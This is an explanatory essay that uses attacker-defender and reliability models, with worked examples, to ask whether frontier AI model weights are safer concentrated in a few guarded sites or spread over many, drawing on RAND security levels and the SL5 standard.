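# Guarding Few Sites or Many: Attacker-Defender Models and the Security of Frontier AI Weights

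## The choice between a few guarded sites and many

An attacker-defender model is a mathematical description of a contest in which a defender has a limited budget for protecting valuable things and an attacker chooses where to strike and how hard. Game theorists, economists who study conflict and terrorism researchers use such models to work out, among other things, whether a defender should keep its valuables in a few heavily guarded places or spread them, and the guards, over many. Which is safer depends on the model, usually because the models differ in a few assumptions about the attacker, the defences and the losses.

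The companies that build the most capable AI models now face this question in practice. On 1 October 2026 Reuters reported that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had written to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. He also asked the companies to describe their defences. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never before depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

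That remark fits two opposite worries. A handful of companies may be too few, because a single breach exposes so much, or too many, because each company is a separate way in and one or two better-defended companies would offer fewer. The size of the handful is also uncertain. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley had written to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). One of the nine was Amazon, and Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a question to it about how many Chinese nationals on its staff had privileged access to weights. Neither mailing list is a complete list of holders, meaning organisations that keep frontier weights and pay to defend them.

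### What a thief of weights takes

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a model's weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Frontier weights are the weights of one of the most capable models of the day. They are stored as a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that access to that file is equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the cost of training.

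The standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Besides the weights, a thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

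Stealing model weights, unlike stealing gold, can leave the original in place, so the owner may go on running the model for months without noticing. Recovering the stolen copy would not help, because the thief could already have made others. A backup protects the owner against fire or a failed disk but not against theft, and it gives the thief another place to look for the weights.

A thief who has copied the weights can remove the model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the thief would also face none of the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that push developers towards safe deployment. How much the thief gains depends on which models were already available. The same report estimates that, on prominent benchmarks, the leading closed models are less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. But *AI Security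 Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Both can be right only if the adversary's own models lag well behind the best open ones, or if benchmarks understate the gap.

### The public record

In 2024 RAND reported that the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked beyond recall. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in early 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft, and the safety report lists theft and leakage as separate routes, although a defender loses control of the weights either way.

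Little evidence has appeared since then. In October 2026 Alper wrote that few cases were known of malicious actors stealing weights. The most similar later incident involves Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, hackers used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built AI models. On 24 October an intruder broke into the outside cloud provider that hosts the startup's servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files. UNN mentions no frontier weights, so the safety report's finding stands, but the second intrusion shows that a company's exposure can extend to a supplier's premises.

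Companies have reported far more cases of extraction, or distillation, than of weight theft. In extraction, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The attacker uses the service that the company sells to the public and never touches the file of weights, so moving that file to a more secure site does not stop extraction. But an attacker that has already extracted part of a model's ability has less to gain from stealing the weights.

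A short list of known thefts could mean that few attackers have tried, that the defences have held, or that nobody noticed. RAND gives reasons to take the last possibility seriously. Most sophisticated intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody can therefore estimate the chance of a breach by counting known ones. Any claim about whether fewer or more sites would be safer has to rest on a model and its assumptions.

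### The parts of a model

An asset is something the defender wants to keep from the attacker, in this case a set of frontier weights. A site is any place where a breach gives the attacker the asset. A data centre is the obvious example, but RAND considers five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service that answers customers' queries, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model independently. So one holder may have several sites for a single asset.

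The defender divides a budget among its sites. Consolidation means moving assets and the defence budget into fewer sites, and spreading means moving them into more. In the simplest models, the attacker makes one attempt at one site. In others, it can attack several at once or put more of its resources into the most valuable.

A breach function gives the probability that an attack on a site succeeds, based on defence spending there and sometimes on attack effort as well. Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed against a site with $1 million of protection, and 10% succeed against the same site with $2 million. Those are two points on its breach function. They do not determine the effect of a third million, which is the subject of much of the argument about consolidation.

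The last part is the order of moves. The two sides may choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, or the defender may commit first and the attacker may observe the defenses before striking. A firm that hides which of its ten warehouses holds the goods is closer to the first case, and a bank with a visible vault is in the second.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks on weights into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to defend against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, reprints both scales.

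| Class | Rough upper size of one operation | What the matching security level should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts such attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely thwarts them |
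| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The promise weakens towards the bottom of the table, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 at any cost. The promise also covers only "most" operations, which matters because, according to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A site with a 99% chance of stopping each such operation would still have about a 63% chance of being breached if it faced 100 independent ones.

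Each level is a bundle of measures that RAND assembled from the literature and from interviews with about 30 experts. RAND does not attach a probability of breach to any level, so the levels are not a breach function. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anyone who quantifies the security of frontier weights has to choose between such views.

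### Two measures of "safer"

Safety can mean a low probability of any breach or a low expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, weighted by probability. These two goals often conflict. Suppose the assets are worth 100 in total and an attacker tries every site once, with each attempt succeeding or failing independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of breach at each site | Chance of at least one breach | Expected loss |
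|---|---|---|---|
| One site with everything | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Ten sites, each with a different tenth | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Ten sites, each with a different tenth, better defended | 5% | 40% | 5 |
| Ten sites, each with a full copy | 10% | 65% | 65 |

When every site is equally hard to breach, splitting the assets evenly across ten sites leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes at least one breach far more likely. If each of the ten sites has a 5% chance of being breached, compared with 10% for a single site, the expected loss halves, but the chance of at least one breach is still four times as high. A defender who wants to minimize expected loss would then spread the assets, while one who wants no breach at all would consolidate them. If each site holds a full copy instead, both defenders would prefer one site, because the first theft causes the entire loss and later thefts add nothing,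 which makes ten copies much worse than one on either measure.

The right measure for frontier weights depends on the type of harm. Khanna warned that the theft of one advanced model by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity as a whole. If that is right, the first breach is what matters, and the right measure is the probability of any breach. Commercial damage is closer to additive, since each company loses its own investment, so expected loss is a better measure of it. Khanna also feared that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing weights. This harm falls somewhere between the other two, because one stolen model might close most of the gap, and a second, from another company, would help China only if it could do things the first could not.

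### Merging holders and cutting copies

Consolidation can refer to two different acts. The first is when one holder keeps the same weights in fewer places, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach them. RAND recommends this from SL2 upwards and calls centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. It reasons that an attacker who finds a less secure extra copy still gets the weights, however good the security is elsewhere.

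Merging holders, a larger step, would combine companies, or at least their most advanced models and security budgets, leaving fewer owners and perhaps fewer distinct models. The merged holder might have more to spend on each site and more to lose at each. But if it needed as many data centres as before to serve the same customers, the number of copies would hardly change. Five separate companies could also each cut their copies without merging. RAND's advice about copies is therefore not evidence that a single national AI project would be safer than several companies.

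Consolidation also affects weights and know-how differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A merger would bring more of those people into one organisation, but it would not confine what they know to secured servers.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

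The choice depends heavily on how much each increase in spending improves security. If each additional million spent at a site cuts the chance of a breach as sharply as the last, concentrating the budget at a few sites greatly reduces the risk. If the gains fade quickly, some of the money would do more good elsewhere. No public data show how breach rates at AI companies change with spending, so the returns have to be assumed, and this is probably the most consequential assumption.

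How losses combine matters nearly as much, as the example with full copies shows. The attacker may need one model, every model, or several pieces that are useless on their own.

An attacker that can see and compare the sites' defences will look for the site that is weakest relative to its value, so extra guards at one site may divert the attack to another. An attacker that cannot compare them may waste its effort on a well-defended site.

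The scale of the attack is also uncertain. Many models fix the attacker's effort in advance, but a state might mount a larger operation against a more valuable target, so consolidation could provoke the attack it was meant to withstand. A state that can run a hundred operations a year also does not have to limit itself to one target.

Finally, spending on security depends on who sets the budget. A single owner of all the sites would count every loss. The five companies that received Khanna's letters each set their own budgets, and a company that considers only its own losses will spend less than the public would want if most of the harm from a theft falls on other people.

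## What extra spending buys at one site

At the site in the earlier example, a second $1 million of protection cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. Suppose a defender has $2 million and can divide its assets in half. If it keeps everything at one site, an attack has a 10% chance of taking everything. If it uses two sites with $1 million each, an attack on one of them has a 20% chance of taking half. The expected loss is a tenth of the total either way. One site would be better if the second million cut the chance of a breach to 8%, and two would be better if it cut the chance only to 12%.

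The same comparison works for any number of sites. The defender has a budget B and assets worth V, and divides both equally among n sites. The attacker strikes one site, once. Let p(d) be the chance of a breach at a site with defence spending d. The expected loss is V × p(B) with one site and (V/n) × p(B/n) with n sites, so consolidation wins when

p(B) < p(B/n) / n

Moving everything from n sites into one puts n times as much value at risk in a single attack, but also makes n times as much money available to defend that site. For the move to reduce the expected loss, the extra money has to cut the chance of a breach by more than a factor of n. The value V cancels out, so in this model the condition is the same whether the assets are worth a million dollars or a trillion.

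The condition applies to expected loss when each site holds its own share of the value. If every site holds a full copy, or the defender wants no breach at all, there is no division by n, and one site is better whenever spending reduces the chance of a breach.

### Exponential returns

The exponential breach function is p = e^(−kd), where k measures how effectively spending d reduces the chance of a breach, p. Each additional million removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Suppose a breach is certain with no spending, and each $10 million halves its probability. The table gives the expected loss as a share of the total value.

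| Total budget | One site | Two sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 35.4% | 9.3% |
| $20 million | 25% | 25% | 8.7% |
| $40 million | 6.3% | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| $80 million | 0.4% | 3.1% | 5.7% |

One site and two sites tie at $20 million. Below that the defender should spread, and above it the defender should consolidate. The general condition comes from putting the exponential into the inequality and taking logarithms, which gives kB − kB/n > ln(n), or

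kB > n ln(n) / (n − 1)

The right-hand side is 1.39 for two sites, 2.01 for five and 2.56 for ten. If each $10 million halves the chance of a breach, those values correspond to budgets of $20 million, $29 million and $37 million, and to breach chances at the single site of 25%, 13% and 8%. So under exponential returns, a defender should merge ten sites into one only if an attack on the merged site would succeed less than about 8% of the time.

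The threshold rises with n, so with $40 million, one site is better than any number from two to twelve, but thirteen sites are slightly better than one. Three is the worst choice. Each of the thirteen sites has an 81% chance of being breached, but a breach gives the attacker only a thirteenth of the value. This result holds only if the attacker stops after one attack.

### Ratio returns

The ratio form makes the chance of a breach a/(a + d), where d is defence spending and a is the attacker's effort, measured in the same units and fixed in advance. When the two sides spend equally, the attack succeeds half the time. The expected loss, as a share of V, is a/(a + B) with one site and a/(na + B) with n sites. Each extra site increases the denominator, so spreading always reduces the expected loss.

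If the attacker spends $10 million and the defender $40 million, the expected loss is 20% with one site, 16.7% with two and 7.1% with ten. Increasing the defender's budget narrows the gap, but the expected loss is always higher with one site. If the defender spends $400 million, the expected loss is 2.44% with one site and 2.38% with two, a difference too small to matter compared with anything the model leaves out.

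The two forms give different results when a well-defended site receives more money. Under the exponential form in the table above, doubling a site's spending from $20 million to $40 million cuts the chance of a breach from 25% to 6.3%, a factor of four. Under the ratio form, with $10 million of attack effort, the same increase cuts it from 33% to 20%, a factor of less than two. Doubling the spending always cuts the risk by less than half under the ratio form, but consolidating two sites into one requires cutting it by more than half.

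The ratio form has respectable theoretical support. The economists Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of contest success functions into four types and find that the family containing the ratio form can be derived in all four. But these derivations are not based on measurements, so they give no reason to think that break-ins at data centres follow this curve rather than the exponential one.

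### How decisive an advantage is

A more general version raises both sides' efforts to a power m, so the chance of a breach is a^m/(a^m + d^m). Setting m = 1 gives the simple ratio form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls m the mass effect parameter. It is also known as the decisiveness exponent, because a high m lets a small advantage in resources produce a large advantage in results.

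Consolidation now wins when

(B/a)^m × (1 − n^(1−m)) > n − 1

If m is 1 or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative and spreading always wins. If m is greater than 1, consolidation wins once the defender's total budget exceeds the attacker's effort by a large enough multiple:

| Decisiveness m | Two sites into one | Five into one | Ten into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.27 times | 3.74 times | 5.57 times |
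| 2 | 1.41 times | 2.24 times | 3.16 times |
| 3 | 1.10 times | 1.61 times | 2.09 times |

To check one entry, suppose m = 2 and the attacker spends $10 million. A defender who spends $30 million, three times as much, is well above the 1.41 multiple and loses on average 10% of the value with one site and 15.4% with two. A defender who spends $10 million is below the multiple and loses 50% with one site and 40% with two.

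As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the auction form, in which the higher bidder always wins. A defender with less money than the attacker should then spread, since consolidating at one site would mean losing everything. A defender with more money than the attacker, but less than n times as much, should consolidate and lose nothing. A defender with more than n times the attacker's money loses nothing whether it spreads or consolidates.

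Consolidating n sites into one wins if multiplying a site's spending by n divides its risk by more than n. This can happen even when returns are diminishing, meaning that each extra dollar reduces the risk by fewer percentage points than the one before. The exponential form has diminishing returns at every level of spending, and consolidation can still win. Hirshleifer shows that with m above 1, returns increase at first and then diminish. With m = 2, they start to diminish when the defender spends 58% as much as the attacker. At the break-even budget for two sites, each site spends 71% as much as the attacker, so returns are already diminishing.

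Hirshleifer also proposes a form in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. He argues that the ratio form suits contests on an undifferentiated battlefield with full information, while the difference form suits contests with refuges, imperfect information and a victor who can tire or lose concentration. Hacking a data centre looks more like the second kind of contest, though Hirshleifer was writing about armies. Once the defender is well ahead, the difference form behaves much like the exponential, so a rich enough defender should again consolidate.

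### A fixed cost at each site

So far we have assumed that the first dollar spent at a site buys some protection. Suppose instead that each site needs a fixed outlay F, perhaps for a fence or a guardroom, before further spending has any effect. Defending one site then leaves B − F for useful spending, while splitting the budget equally among n sites leaves B/n − F at each.

A fixed cost seems bound to favour consolidation, because a defender with one site pays it once. Under the ratio form with m = 1, this is right if the cost is large enough. As long as each site can still afford its fixed cost, consolidation wins exactly when F exceeds the attack effort a. The n-site denominator, formerly na + B, becomes na + B − nF, so each additional site adds a and takes away F. Neither the budget nor the number of sites affects the rule. With a budget of $60 million and an attacker who spends $10 million,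 the expected losses are:

| Fixed cost per site | One site | Two sites |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| $10 million | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| $15 million | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Under the exponential form, the fixed cost F does not affect the comparison between few sites and many, as long as each site's share of the budget, B/n, covers it. Subtracting F from a site's useful spending multiplies its chance of a breach by the same factor whether there is one site or ten, so the factor cancels.

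The fixed cost F changes the comparison only when each site's share of the budget, B/n, no longer covers it, and the change can unexpectedly favor spreading. Suppose again that each halving costs $10 million, and that the budget is $24 million. Without a fixed cost, the expected loss is 18.9% with one site and 21.8% with two. With a fixed cost of $15 million, a single site has only $9 million left for useful spending, and the expected loss is 53.6%. With two sites, the $12 million available for each buys no protection, but an attack on one still takes only half the value, so the expected loss is 50%. If F is instead the price of opening a site, the defender can afford only one.

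### Diminishing returns in the Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known economic model of security budgets comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm decides how much to spend on protecting one set of information. They assumed diminishing returns throughout, so each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before.

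Gordon and Loeb used two families of breach function, both starting from v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. In one family, spending z lowers the chance to v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the money is and β is at least 1. With β = 1 this is the ratio form multiplied by v, so spreading is always better. With β = 2, merging two sites into one is better once αB exceeds 1.41. In the other family, the chance falls exponentially with spending, to v^(αz + 1). Both families satisfy the assumption of diminishing returns, so we can't tell from that assumption alone whether to consolidate.

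In the exponential family, k equals α × ln(1/v), where v is the initial chance of a breach, so each dollar reduces the risk by a smaller proportion when the information is very exposed. With α = 0.00001 per dollar, a value Gordon and Loeb use in an example, halving the risk costs $100,000 if the initial chance of a breach is 50%, and about $658,000 if it is 90%. The budget at which two sites should become one rises from $200,000 to about $1.3 million. If frontier weights are very exposed to the most capable states today, as RAND's experts thought, a holder whose returns follow this curve would need a large budget before it was better to spend it all at one site.

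The model is best known for its result that, for both families, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra security. This result doesn't justify a ceiling on spending to protect frontier weights, because Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and assumed that new security spending has no fixed costs. They acknowledged that real investments often come in discrete increments, and that a firm facing a large enough fixed cost would not invest at all. They also held the likelihood of an attack constant, regardless of the information's value.

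### Layers and routes

One argument for exponential returns is that security often comes in layers. If an attacker has to get through every layer, and each layer costs $10 million and independently stops half the attacks that reach it, every extra $10 million halves the risk.

Much real security spending goes toward closing alternative routes instead. RAND's 2024 study mapped 38 ways of attacking model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Suppose a site has only three routes, each gives the attacker an independent 50% chance, and the attacker tries them all. The chance of a breach is 87.5%. Closing one route lowers it to 75%, closing a second lowers it to 50%, and closing the last lowers it to zero. If each route takes the same amount of work to close, the first closure reduces the risk by 12.5 percentage points, the second by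 25, and the third by 50. A defender that spreads its budget so thinly that every site keeps one route open has wasted much of it.

Spending at a real site probably combines both patterns. The early steps may cost AI companies little, since RAND's study of research know-how found that the measures at lower levels closely match practices most frontier developers might already follow. Thiergart leads the task force on SL5, RAND's highest security level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and weights, she informally estimated that most frontier companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few beginning on SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). The steps beyond that are larger and take longer.

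### The SL5 standard and RAND's inference centres

The task force published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on measures that a company must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering suitable chips and vetting staff. They aim to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They plan for attackers in RAND's top class, OC5.

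The standard puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and its chips run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, so copying out a large model would take too long to be practical even if the attacker got past the other defences.

The standard bases the construction around the enclave on the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding blocks radio emissions, and interlocking doors control entry. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If that means two people on duty around the clock, each site needs at least nine full-time staff for this task alone, assuming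 a 40-hour week.

Even a company that paid for all of this might not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough without government help, and whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower design, for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models but do not train them. The facilities divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect these with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build them today, whereas in 2024 it thought SL5 was out of reach at any price. The trade-off is that the facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security,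 emergency response and pilot projects, not as a general replacement for commercial data centres.

These limits show a weakness in the basic comparison, which assumes that a merged site has the same breach function as a small one. Thiergart warned in her 2025 talk that a more complex system gives attackers more to attack. A site that takes over the training, research and customer service of several others will have more software and more people with access. In the exponential example with $40 million, the expected loss is 6.3% with one site and 12.5% with two. If the larger site's complexity raises the cost of each halving from $10 million to $15 million, its expected loss rises to 15.7%, and the defender would do better to keep two sites.

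### Published costs

Neither the SL5 standard nor RAND's summary of its inference centres gives cost estimates. The only published figure for SL5 is very rough. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities, built jointly by government and industry, would require "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo does not say how many facilities this would buy, or how much of the money would pay for security rather than for the chips, buildings and power that an ordinary data centre also needs, so the figure is not an estimate of F.

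Delay also costs money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If secure construction added a year, the delay could account for a large part of the cost of security. But this cost probably depends more on the amount of computing delayed than on the number of sites. Ten 10-megawatt centres, each a year late, might lose about as much in total as one 100-megawatt centre. If so, delay gives little reason to consolidate.

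Existing sites may be the most expensive to secure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security features in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective, and sometimes the only way to have them. A holder with several ordinary data centres might therefore find it cheaper to build one new secure site than to convert several existing ones, even if it could have afforded to build several secure sites from scratch.

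### Which costs recur

How much consolidation saves depends on what drives the cost of each measure. The SL5 standard does not sort its requirements by what drives their cost, so the division below is an inference from the standard.

| Measure | What its cost mainly grows with |
|---|---|
| Secure perimeter, alarms, controlled entrances, staff on duty | Number of sites |
| Shielded racks, chips with protected memory | Amount of computing |
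| Paired encryption devices | Number of links between sites |
| Chip security designs, vetting rules, tested and signed code | Mostly paid once, then reused |

Only the top row behaves like F. A holder that moves the same computers from ten buildings into one saves on entrances and guards but still has to shield about as many racks. The number of links can grow faster than the number of sites. Ten sites that all connect directly to one another have 45 links, but only nine if one site serves as a hub. The standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several places, a drawback of spreading out that a security budget would not show.

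Merging companies differs most from merging sites in the bottom row. Suppose two companies each have one site, $30 million and the same exponential returns as before, and a secure design costs $10 million. If each company pays for its own design, each has $20 million left to spend and the expected loss is 12.5% of their combined assets. If they share one design, each has $25 million left and the loss falls to 8.8%. Merging the companies but keeping both sites would not lower it further. Moving everything into one site would lower the loss to 3.1%, but that further reduction comes from concentrating the guarding, not from saving on the design.

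Current plans already include sharing. The SL5 standard is public, and Nevo proposes small pilot centres where companies and agencies could test components and learn from one another's results. But sites built to one design also share its flaws. The standard guards against this on encrypted links leaving a facility by requiring two devices in series from different suppliers. A shared flaw makes no difference if the attacker strikes only once, but an attacker who can strike repeatedly would need to find it only once to use it at every site with that design.

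## Whether the attacker needs one copy, every copy or several pieces

An attacker who can strike repeatedly may not need to succeed every time. Suppose an attacker tries all five of a holder's sites, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. On average, one attempt will succeed. That is enough for a thief if every site holds a full copy of the weights. A thief who must collect pieces from three of the five sites is much less likely to succeed, and a saboteur who wants to destroy every copy will almost certainly fail.

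The binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n sites fall when each falls with probability p:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sites out of n. There are ten ways to choose three sites out of five, and each has a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.512%, so the chance that exactly three fall is 5.12%. Adding the chances of exactly four (0.64%) and all five (0.03%) gives 5.8%. For k = 1 it is quicker to subtract the chance that every site holds, 0.8⁵, from 1.

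| What the attacker needs | Chance of success against five sites |
|---|---|
| Any one | 67% |
| Any two | 26% |
| Any three | 5.8% |
| Any four | 0.7% |
| All five | 0.03% |

If the holder had only one site, defended no better than these, every attacker in the table would succeed 20% of the time. Compared with one site, five are therefore much worse against a thief who needs a single copy and much better against a saboteur.

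Merging the five sites would also let the holder spend the whole defense budget on one. Under the ratio form with m = 1, a site that falls 20% of the time is defended with four times the attacker's spending, so the merged site would be defended with twenty times the attacker's spending and fall 4.8% of the time. With five separate sites, the risk is 67% if the attacker needs to steal one copy, 5.8% if the attacker needs three pieces, and 0.03% if the attacker must destroy every copy. Merging is therefore far better in the first case, slightly better in the second, and far worse in the third.

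Under the exponential form, if a site with no defensive spending is certain to be breached, the merged site is breached 0.03% of the time. This is exactly the saboteur's chance against five separate sites, because e^(−kB/5) raised to the fifth power is e^(−kB). Against either kind of thief, the merged site is much safer than the five separate sites.

### Series and parallel systems

Reliability engineers, who study how machines and networks fail, distinguish between series and parallel systems. A series system works only if every component works, like an old string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb burns out. A parallel system works as long as one component does, like a hospital with several generators, any of which can power the building. Between them are k-of-n systems, which work as long as at least k of their n components do.

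The economic literature uses different names for the same structures. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) call a network "weakest-link" if the defender must hold every target to keep it, and "best-shot" if holding at least one is enough. They place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum from exposure to redundancy. They credit both names to Hirshleifer, who coined them in 1983 for public goods that several people pay for.

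If five sites each hold a full copy of a model, the sites are in series for secrecy, because the weights stay secret only if all five stay secure. They are in parallel for survival, because the weights survive if any one site does. Splitting the weights into five pieces that are useless unless combined reverses this. An attacker must then steal all five pieces to get the weights, but needs to destroy only one to make them unrecoverable.

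Much of the engineering literature is only about whether a system survives an attack. In *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, Hausken (2007) models a general game between a defender who wants a system to keep working and one or more attackers who want to stop it. He criticises earlier reliability research for usually assuming a fixed threat, when human attackers adapt to the defences. But his framework treats theft mainly as a way of making the system less reliable. Copying weights does not do that, so applying such a framework to weights requires redefining "working" as "still secret".

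### Another copy or better guards

A defender who fears destruction can buy another copy or protect the existing ones better. Suppose the defender's budget is $60 million, each copy costs $5 million before protection, and the attacker spends $10 million at every site. The defender divides the rest of the budget equally among the sites, and the chance of a breach follows the ratio form.

| Copies | Protection per site | Chance that one site falls | Chance that all fall | Chance that at least one falls |
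|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 million | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | $25 million | 29% | 8.2% | 49% |
| 3 | $15 million | 40% | 6.4% | 78% |
| 4 | $10 million | 50% | 6.3% | 94% |
| 6 | $5 million | 67% | 8.8% | 99.9% |

The best number of copies is one against a thief and four against a saboteur, although three is nearly as good against a saboteur. Each copy beyond the fourth takes more from the protection of the others than it adds.

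Under the exponential form, again assuming a breach is certain at zero spending, extra copies never help, even against a saboteur. The chance that every site is breached depends only on total spending on protection, and each extra copy reduces that total by $5 million.

Physical distance between copies can also change the decisiveness of the contest, m. Hausken associates dispersed components with a low m and components close together with a high m. He draws this from the history of warfare, so it is at best suggestive for computer networks. Suppose a saboteur spends $10 million at each place it attacks, and m is 1 when two copies are apart and 2 when they share one compound. At least one copy is then more likely to survive at separate sites if the defender has less than $13.3 million in total, and in the shared compound if the defender has more. If the defender has $40 million, the saboteur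 destroys both copies 11% of the time when they are apart and 5.9% of the time when they are together. If m were 1 in both cases, separate sites would always be better.

Dispersal also has a disadvantage. Hausken gives the example of an underground transport system, which is expensive to defend and cheap to attack because it is spread over a city. The reverse is true of a target deep inside a mountain.

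### Missiles among empty shelters

In the late 1970s American planners worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy the country's land-based missiles in their silos. They planned to move a small number of new MX missiles secretly among a much larger number of shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. The United States never built the shelters, but the plan is a clear example of spreading assets out to protect them from destruction.

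If a defender hides ten missiles at random among 200 shelters, an attacker with 100 warheads, each of which destroys one shelter, will destroy five missiles on average. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is less than 0.1%. If enough missiles would survive for the defender to retaliate, the attacker has little reason to strike.

A thief who wants one missile and can search 100 of the same 200 shelters would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. An arrangement that almost guarantees that some missiles survive also almost guarantees that such a thief finds one.

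However, a thief benefits from more missiles, not more shelters. If there is only one missile, a thief who searches 100 shelters finds it half the time, and one who searches ten finds it 5% of the time. Empty shelters therefore protect against both threats, as long as the attacker cannot tell which are empty.

The nearest equivalent for weights is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders and raises an alarm. RAND's measures for SL3 include honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access. RAND adds that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. A decoy has to look like a real site to an intruder who may have studied the network for months, and a site that runs a frontier model for customers is hard to imitate cheaply.

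### Theft and destruction together

*Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) models a defender who fears both theft and destruction. The defender divides the information into blocks and stores one or more copies of each. A thief needs a copy of every block, while a saboteur needs to destroy every copy of only one block, because the rest are then useless. More blocks make theft harder, and more copies of each block make destruction harder.

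If there are b blocks with c copies of each, every copy is at its own site, and each site falls independently with probability p, the two risks are:

Theft = (1 − (1 − p)^c)^b

Destruction = 1 − (1 − p^c)^b

With p at 20% for both theft and destruction, some arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Sites | Theft | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, one copy | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| One block, five copies | 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
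| Five blocks, one copy of each | 5 | 0.03% | 67% |
| Three blocks, three copies of each | 9 | 12% | 2.4% |
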